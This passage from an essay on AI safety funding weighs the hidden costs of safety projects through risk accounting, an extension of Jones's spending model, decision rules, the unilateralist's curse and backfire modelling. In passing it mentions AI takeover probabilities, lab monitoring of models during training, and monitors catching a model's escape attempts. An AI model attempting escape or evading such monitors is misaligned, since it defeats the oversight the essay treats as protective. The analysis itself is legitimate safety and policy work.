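The government tightened its control of the research and also paid for much more of it. Before the attacks, American laboratories had to register if they transferred the most dangerous germs, but not if they only kept them. A 2002 law required laboratories that kept them to register too, and required the government to screen the people with access. Meanwhile, annual spending on civilian biodefence rose from under $1 billion to several billion, and as a result many more scientists began to handle the germs.

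Screening newcomers does little to stop a trusted insider, and Ivins kept his access for years after the letters. In 2012, the government added continuing checks on the reliability of people who work with the most dangerous germs. OpenAI has made a comparable change much faster. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and it expects staff to pause the work after a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

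New rules don't guarantee that an organisation knows what it has. In 2009, more than seven years after the letters, the army laboratory where Ivins had worked suspended most of its research to count its stocks. It found more than 9,000 vials that were not recorded in its database.

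## How to count hidden costs when choosing what to fund

The harms that safety work might do are measured in different units. Spillover means lost days, false reassurance makes a bad release more likely, and a failed campaign may lead to the loss of a state's existing laws. To compare an interpretability project with a lobbying campaign, a funder has to convert them all into percentage points of risk.

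### An account for a single project

The account has one benefit and three costs:

net effect = risk removed − acceleration cost − deployment cost − backlash cost.

- Risk removed is how much the project would lower the probability of catastrophe if it had no side effects.
- Acceleration cost is the risk it adds by bringing powerful AI closer.
- Deployment cost is the risk it adds by leading developers to build, release or test systems that they would otherwise have left alone. Accidents during safety tests belong here too.
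- Backlash cost is the protection people lose because the project provoked opponents.

Most entries are the probability of an effect multiplied by its size. If a project has a 5% chance of causing a release that adds 0.3 points of risk, its deployment cost is 0.015 points. The chance that published warnings teach models to misbehave could have its own entry, but on current evidence it would be close to zero.

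The formula leaves out misallocation because that loss is whatever the researchers would have achieved elsewhere. A project with a net effect of 0.010 points is a bad choice if the same people could achieve 0.015 on another one. So the last step is to compare the project with the best alternative use of its staff and money. The best alternative may differ for each, since a donor can easily move money from interpretability to lobbying, but an interpretability researcher may be a poor lobbyist.

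### The price of a lost day

Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 1 percentage point. Each day lost would then raise the risk by 1/365 of a point, or about 0.0027. Christiano thinks his early work on RLHF and language models lost roughly five days, which would add about 0.014 points. Habryka's minimum estimate for RLHF is four to eight weeks, which would add 0.08 to 0.15 points.

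The value placed on an extra year of preparation has to fit the size of the total risk. Valuing a year at one percentage point of risk makes sense for someone who puts the total risk at 10% and thinks a year of preparation would remove a tenth of it. Someone who puts the total at 1% can't use that figure without assuming that one more year would make AI completely safe.

Pessimists should place a much higher value on time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which the chance of an AI takeover is 75% if companies go through the last stages of development at full speed, and around 40% if outside assessors limit the risk each company may take. Gan models this difference as the effect of a twelve-month pause. If that's right, a year's delay lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, and losing five days of it raises the risk by 0.48 points. This probably overstates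 the value of time alone, because the assessors would also push companies towards safer methods.

The hidden cost also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the danger from a model of a given capability. If the research were half as productive, the company would need 5.8 months, so each month of delay would be worth much less.

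Delay can even do harm. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating an AI model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which is the same however slowly the company gets there. If nobody learned anything from safety research, moving computing power from capability research to safety research would raise the total risk in his model, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. Few people think safety research is that useless, but delay still helps only if somebody uses the extra time well.

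Some days also matter more than others. The AI Futures Project most wants extra time late in development, when AI systems would be capable enough to help with safety research. A single jump in capabilities doesn't shorten that period, but a permanently faster rate of progress does, so days lost to a faster rate should count for more.

### Four kinds of project

The following examples use a total risk of 10% and a price of one point a year. Every input is invented for illustration.

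- **A training method** makes models follow instructions more reliably. It has a 20% chance of removing 0.2 points of risk, and it brings powerful AI forward by five days. It also has a 5% chance of leading to a release that adds 0.3 points.
- **An interpretability project** has a 5% chance of removing 0.3 points. It costs half a day and has a 1% chance of giving a developer false confidence, which would add 0.2 points.
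- **A set of risk evaluations** has a 10% chance of revealing a danger early enough to remove 0.25 points. It costs half a day, because developers can use the tests as targets, and has a 3% chance of missing a danger and leading to a release that adds 0.2 points.
- **A policy campaign** has a 30% chance of winning a law that would remove 0.2 points. It also raises the chance that Congress overrides both this law and existing state laws from 20% to 35%. The existing laws remove 0.1 points.

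The campaign reduces risk by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.048 points. Backlash adds a 15% chance of losing all the expected protection, for an expected loss of 0.15 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 0.024 points.

| Project | Risk removed | Acceleration cost | Deployment cost | Backlash cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0 | +0.011 |
| Interpretability | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | +0.012 |
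| Risk evaluations | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0 | +0.018 |
| Policy campaign | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | +0.024 |

The training method removes more than twice as much risk as the interpretability project, but the two are about equal once its side effects are counted. A researcher who could work equally well on any of the first three would achieve 0.007 points less by choosing the training method over the evaluations. A donor might do even better by funding the campaign, if good campaigners are short of money.

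Because the inputs are invented, the ranking means little. The exercise is more useful for finding out which input could reverse the verdict on each project:

| Project | It does net harm if |
|---|---|
| Training method | It costs more than 9 days, not 5 |
| Interpretability | Its chance of success is below about 1%, not 5% |
| Risk evaluations | The chance of a harmful false reassurance is above 12%, not 3% |
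| Policy campaign | The chance of preemption rises above 50%, not to 35% |

A funder with a week to investigate the training method should spend it examining spillover. A week on the interpretability project would be better spent assessing whether the research is likely to work.

Pessimists and optimists may also disagree about which projects do harm. Suppose the total risk is 75%, a year is worth 35 points, and each project's benefits and the harm it does through deployment grow in proportion to the total risk. The training method now adds 0.29 points of risk, because losing five days does so much harm. The interpretability project still removes 0.05 points and the evaluations remove 0.09. This may explain some of the anger about RLHF, since people who think disaster is likely see losing the same few days as far more harmful.

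### Counterfactuals and double counting

A funder who adjusts only the harms for what would have happened without the grant can greatly overstate the grant's value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI company would have developed the training method at about the same time anyway. The grant makes a difference in only the other 20% of cases, so its net effect is a fifth of 0.011, or about 0.002 points. A funder who discounts the harms by 80% but not the benefits gets 0.034, about fifteen times the correct figure.

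The two discounts can differ. A company has a commercial reason to develop whatever improves its product, and much less reason to develop a safeguard that customers won't notice. If a project produces both, the company might soon have caused most of the harm without the project, but never have provided most of the benefit. A funder who makes this argument should be able to say which part of the work the company would have skipped.

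Double counting is easiest when one event has several effects. ChatGPT's release drew investment into AI, which belongs under acceleration, and gave millions of people access to a new system, which belongs under deployment. Subtracting both is correct only if the deployment entry leaves out the investment. A forecast of how much a safeguard will lower risk may already include companies taking more risk in response. If it does, subtracting a deployment cost for that response would count it twice.

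Misallocation can also be counted twice. If one project has a net effect of 0.010 points and the alternative 0.015, choosing the first loses 0.005 points. A funder who subtracts the 0.015 from the first project's net effect, and then also ranks it below the alternative, has counted the alternative against it twice.

Benefits can overlap too, so adding them up can overstate the total. If two monitors each catch 60% of a model's attempts to escape and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. The second monitor then adds only 24 percentage points, and it would add nothing if it missed the same attempts as the first.

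### Jones's model with a harm term

An account of single projects doesn't determine how large the total budget should be. Jones's model does, but in it safety spending can only lower the risk. The simplest way to allow for hidden costs is to suppose that each unit of spending also adds a fixed amount of risk, κ. The risk is then

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−α*Nx*) + κ*x*,

and the best level of spending satisfies

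*u*′(*c*) = (α*N*φδ₀ · exp(−α*Nx*) − κ) · β*V*.

The only change from Jones's condition is that κ reduces the benefit of each extra unit of spending.

Jones's baseline values are α*N* = 6.93, φδ₀ = 0.005 and β*V* ≈ 122, with *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*² and annual income set to 1. The first unit of spending therefore removes risk at a rate of 6.93 × 0.005, or about 0.035, so the first 1% of GDP a year removes roughly 0.035 percentage points of risk over the decade. With κ at zero, solving the condition gives Jones's answer of 15.8% of GDP. The rows below it extend his model and are not his findings.

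| Harm per unit, as a share of the first unit's benefit | Best spending at Jones's baseline (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk | Best spending with corrected costs and a 5% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 12.8 | 0.75% | 6.4 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 0.85% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.95% | 0.4 |
| 76% or more | 0 | 1.00% | 0 |

The last column corrects the accounting problem in Jones's baseline. It starts from a risk of 5% because the corrected optimum is already zero at a risk of 1%.

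If each unit of spending does harm equal to a quarter of the first unit's benefit, the best budget falls by more than two fifths. The benefit of each extra unit shrinks as spending grows, while the harm stays the same, so the harm matters most for the last units. At that level of harm, spending beyond 20% of GDP would raise the risk, and the threshold would fall to 10% if the harm were half the first unit's benefit.

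At Jones's baseline, the best budget falls to zero when the harm reaches 76% of the first unit's benefit. The first dollar would still lower the risk at that point, but by too little to be worth spending. In the corrected version, the cutoff is 53%.

These results assume that each extra dollar does the same harm. If that harm instead shrank along with the dollar's benefit, always cancelling a quarter of it, the best budget at Jones's baseline would be 12.7% of GDP, not 9.0%. If it always cancelled half, the best budget would be 8.3%, not 4.0%. Assuming constant harm per dollar may be too pessimistic if most spillover comes from a few early ideas, or too optimistic if funders pick the least harmful projects first.

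Donors' $1.8 billion for 2026 is less than 0.01% of US GDP, so the table gives them no reason to worry that they are spending too much in total. At that scale, donors only need to know whether the harm is below the cutoff. Whether hidden costs cancel 10% or 40% of the benefit is important for a government planning to spend hundreds of billions, but makes little difference to whether a donor should give another million.

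Two economists who discussed Jones's paper raised problems that would enter the model through κ. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that one can separate spending on safety from the speed of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, worries that if the United States pays for safety research, other countries may leave it to cover the cost, and that if it restrains its own AI companies, other countries may take more risks to get ahead. Suppose American restraint removes 0.10 points of risk and other countries add 0.03 in response. The harm is then 30% of the benefit, even if no American researcher or company does anything wrong.

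Chevalier also compares AI with asteroids, where defence has few obvious hidden costs. The United States has tested a way of deflecting them, and only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. But by her rough calculation, American spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of what Jones's method would suggest. Governments can evidently spend too little on a catastrophic risk even when hardly anyone thinks the remedy is dangerous.

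### Choosing a decision rule

Even with a complete account, funders can disagree about how to use it. The simplest rule is to fund whatever has the highest expected net effect for its cost. This rule depends on the estimates, which is a problem when a funder compares many projects, because the funder has probably overestimated the one with the highest estimate out of a hundred.

A minimum ratio of safety gain to capability gain is easier to apply. A funder might insist on at least five days of safety progress for each day of capability progress. If a day of capability progress does five times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, and there are no other harms, this rule accepts exactly the projects that do net good. It is a poor way to rank them, though:

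| Safety progress | Capability progress | Ratio | Net gain, in days of safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 10 | 5 |
| 100 days | 12 days | 8.3 | 40 |

The smaller project has the better ratio but does an eighth as much good. A funder who always picked the highest ratio would end up with tiny, harmless projects.

More cautious funders might refuse any project with a serious chance of backfiring, even if it has the highest expected net effect. Suppose a training method has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.10 points and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.10, for an expected net reduction of 0.03 points. A security fix has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.02 points and otherwise does nothing, so its expected net reduction is 0.01. A funder who maximises the expected effect picks the method, while one who rejects anything with more than a 10% chance of raising the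 risk picks the fix. The second funder gives up 0.02 points of expected risk reduction, which is worth $680 billion if $3.4 quadrillion is at stake.

If the estimates are right, the cautious choice leaves the world in more danger. A 20% chance of adding 0.10 points to a probability adds 0.02 points to it on average, and the method's benefit is larger than that. Caution therefore needs another defence. One is the moral claim that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Another is that people overlook ways their own projects can go wrong. If the method's real chance of backfiring is 50%, not 20%, its net effect is zero. The second defence seems better to me only because a funder can test it, by checking how often past grants had bad effects that nobody predicted.

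Caution about the total risk can also conflict with caution about adding to it. For people who don't trust any single probability, Lashkari suggests considering a rule of choosing the action with the best result under the worst plausible estimate. Suppose that under one theory the total risk is 5% and a project would add 0.10 percentage points, while under another the total risk is 30% and the project would remove 0.05 points. The worst estimate is 30%, and the project would reduce the risk in that case, so a funder following this rule would fund it. A funder who refuses to risk making things worse would reject it because of the first theory. A funder who thought the theories equally likely and wanted to minimise the expected risk would also reject it.

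Spreading money over many projects makes sense when each one has diminishing returns, or when the funder wants to learn which kinds of work succeed. It also makes net harm less likely if the projects fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each project has a 60% chance of doing some good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Dividing the money equally among eleven projects instead of funding just one lowers the chance of net harm from 40% to about 25%, though the expected effect stays the same. Spreading doesn't help much if all the projects depend on one mistaken belief, for instance that AI companies won't use the results to build stronger models.

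### The unilateralist's curse

When a careful funder turns down a dangerous project, another funder may still pay for it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this will happen too often even if everyone means well. When any one of several people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether it is taken. The more people there are, the more likely that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits.

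In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^*N*,

which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

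Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other landowners could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Publication is the clearest case in AI safety. Several teams may know of a training method that would make models both safer and more capable, and if one team publishes it, the others can't take it back. A team in this position should ask why the others have kept quiet, and should set a higher bar for publishing than if it were deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this bar for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common. Someone deciding alone could act on any estimate of the action's value above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, only if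 it is at least 1.

Talking to the other teams is even better, when it's possible. If five people in the model vote on the action with a value of −1, there is about a 3% chance that a majority wrongly approves it, compared with a 58% chance that someone goes ahead if each acts alone. But discussion takes time, the teams may not know about one another, and describing a dangerous method to get advice spreads it.

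The number of teams that know a method also affects how much harm publishing it does. If ten teams know it, one of them will probably publish soon, so a team that publishes now may bring the harm forward by only a few weeks. If only one team knows it, the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply, but that team's decision matters far more.

Funders face the same problem when several of them have already rejected a project. If three donors turn it down because they expect it to speed up AI capabilities, a fourth should find out what they know before approving it. The problem will grow if share sales at AI companies create many new donors. It is smaller in a field with one dominant funder, but then nobody corrects that funder's mistakes.

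The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something. An agreement to pause AI development may need every leading company to join, and the company most pessimistic about it can block it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against enforcing conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who act alone also expose dangers that their colleagues would rather ignore. For example, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic reportedly helped bring about a Senate bill didn't wait for a majority. The case for conformity is much stronger when someone wants to publish a method that nobody can withdraw than when someone wants to raise an alarm that others can check.

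### How analysts and funders handle backfire

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, includes the chance that a project backfires in its cost-effectiveness model. The model simulates a project's effects many times, randomly determining in each run whether the project helps, does nothing or causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Reducing the expected benefit to allow for failure would hide the risk of causing extinction.

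One user listed the default settings for a very large AI safety project, which are placeholders that users can change rather than measurements. The project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it does harm, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. The expected harm is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for every 0.70 of expected benefit, which cancels about 13% of the benefit. The project would do net harm on average only if the harm were more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit.

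The model's results are very unstable, even with a clearly positive average. Rethink Priorities found that when the model allowed for a long future, 150,000 simulations were too few to settle whether the expected value was positive or negative, and billions were needed. Most of the value comes from rare runs in which humanity survives for an extremely long time and spreads quickly through space, so the answer depends on whether the project helps or backfires in those few runs.

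A hidden correlation would be more serious, because extra simulations wouldn't remove it. The model assumes that a project is equally likely to backfire whatever the future is like. Suppose that 1% of possible futures are a million times as valuable as the rest, and that in those futures the chance of backfiring is 80%, not 30%. The average chance of backfiring could still be 30%, but the project's expected value would be negative, because those futures dominate the total and the expected value in them is proportional to 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3, which is below zero. Rethink Priorities warns that such a correlation could make the expected value massively negative, though it knows of no particular reason to believe in one.

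Rethink Priorities has also studied how the ranking of causes changes for donors who are averse to risk, and it distinguishes three broad kinds of risk aversion. The user who listed the default settings reported that AI safety projects came out negative under nearly all the risk-averse weightings, and concluded that donors should put more effort into finding out whether a project helps or harms. A donor who cares only about the total risk of catastrophe has no reason to use those weightings, but one who would feel responsible if a project backfired might adopt them.

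Another approach is to start small and measure the harm. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments make AI companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. The share would begin at about 5%, low enough that the harm would be tolerable even if companies in effect used all of it to advance capabilities. If auditors found that the research did little to advance capabilities, the share could rise to 25%. Publication would discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety work, because their rivals could use the results too. It would also spread any dangerous discovery, so the proposal allows companies to ask auditors for permission to withhold details.

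The project's forecasts assume that giving safety a 25% share would advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5% on them directly, which makes safety research a fifth as useful for capabilities as capability research. That is twice Christiano's guess of a tenth, and neither figure is based on measurement.

Measuring spillover could be worth more than measuring how well safety research works. Gan estimates what a regulator loses by fixing in advance how a company divides its computing power. In ten versions of safety research without spillover, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. With spillover, it reaches 5.9 points in the main scenario. Learning beforehand whether there is spillover would remove that loss, but learning whether safety research is weak would not change it. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have demanded more safety research, because spillover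 makes up for some of the delay that a safety rule causes.

The result comes from one scenario with assumed numbers and free, perfect information. In practice, companies barely keep the records such a measurement would need. Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool, not by task, and Gan notes that the estimate of safety's share of research computing, about 6%, relies on best-effort labels from a single week.
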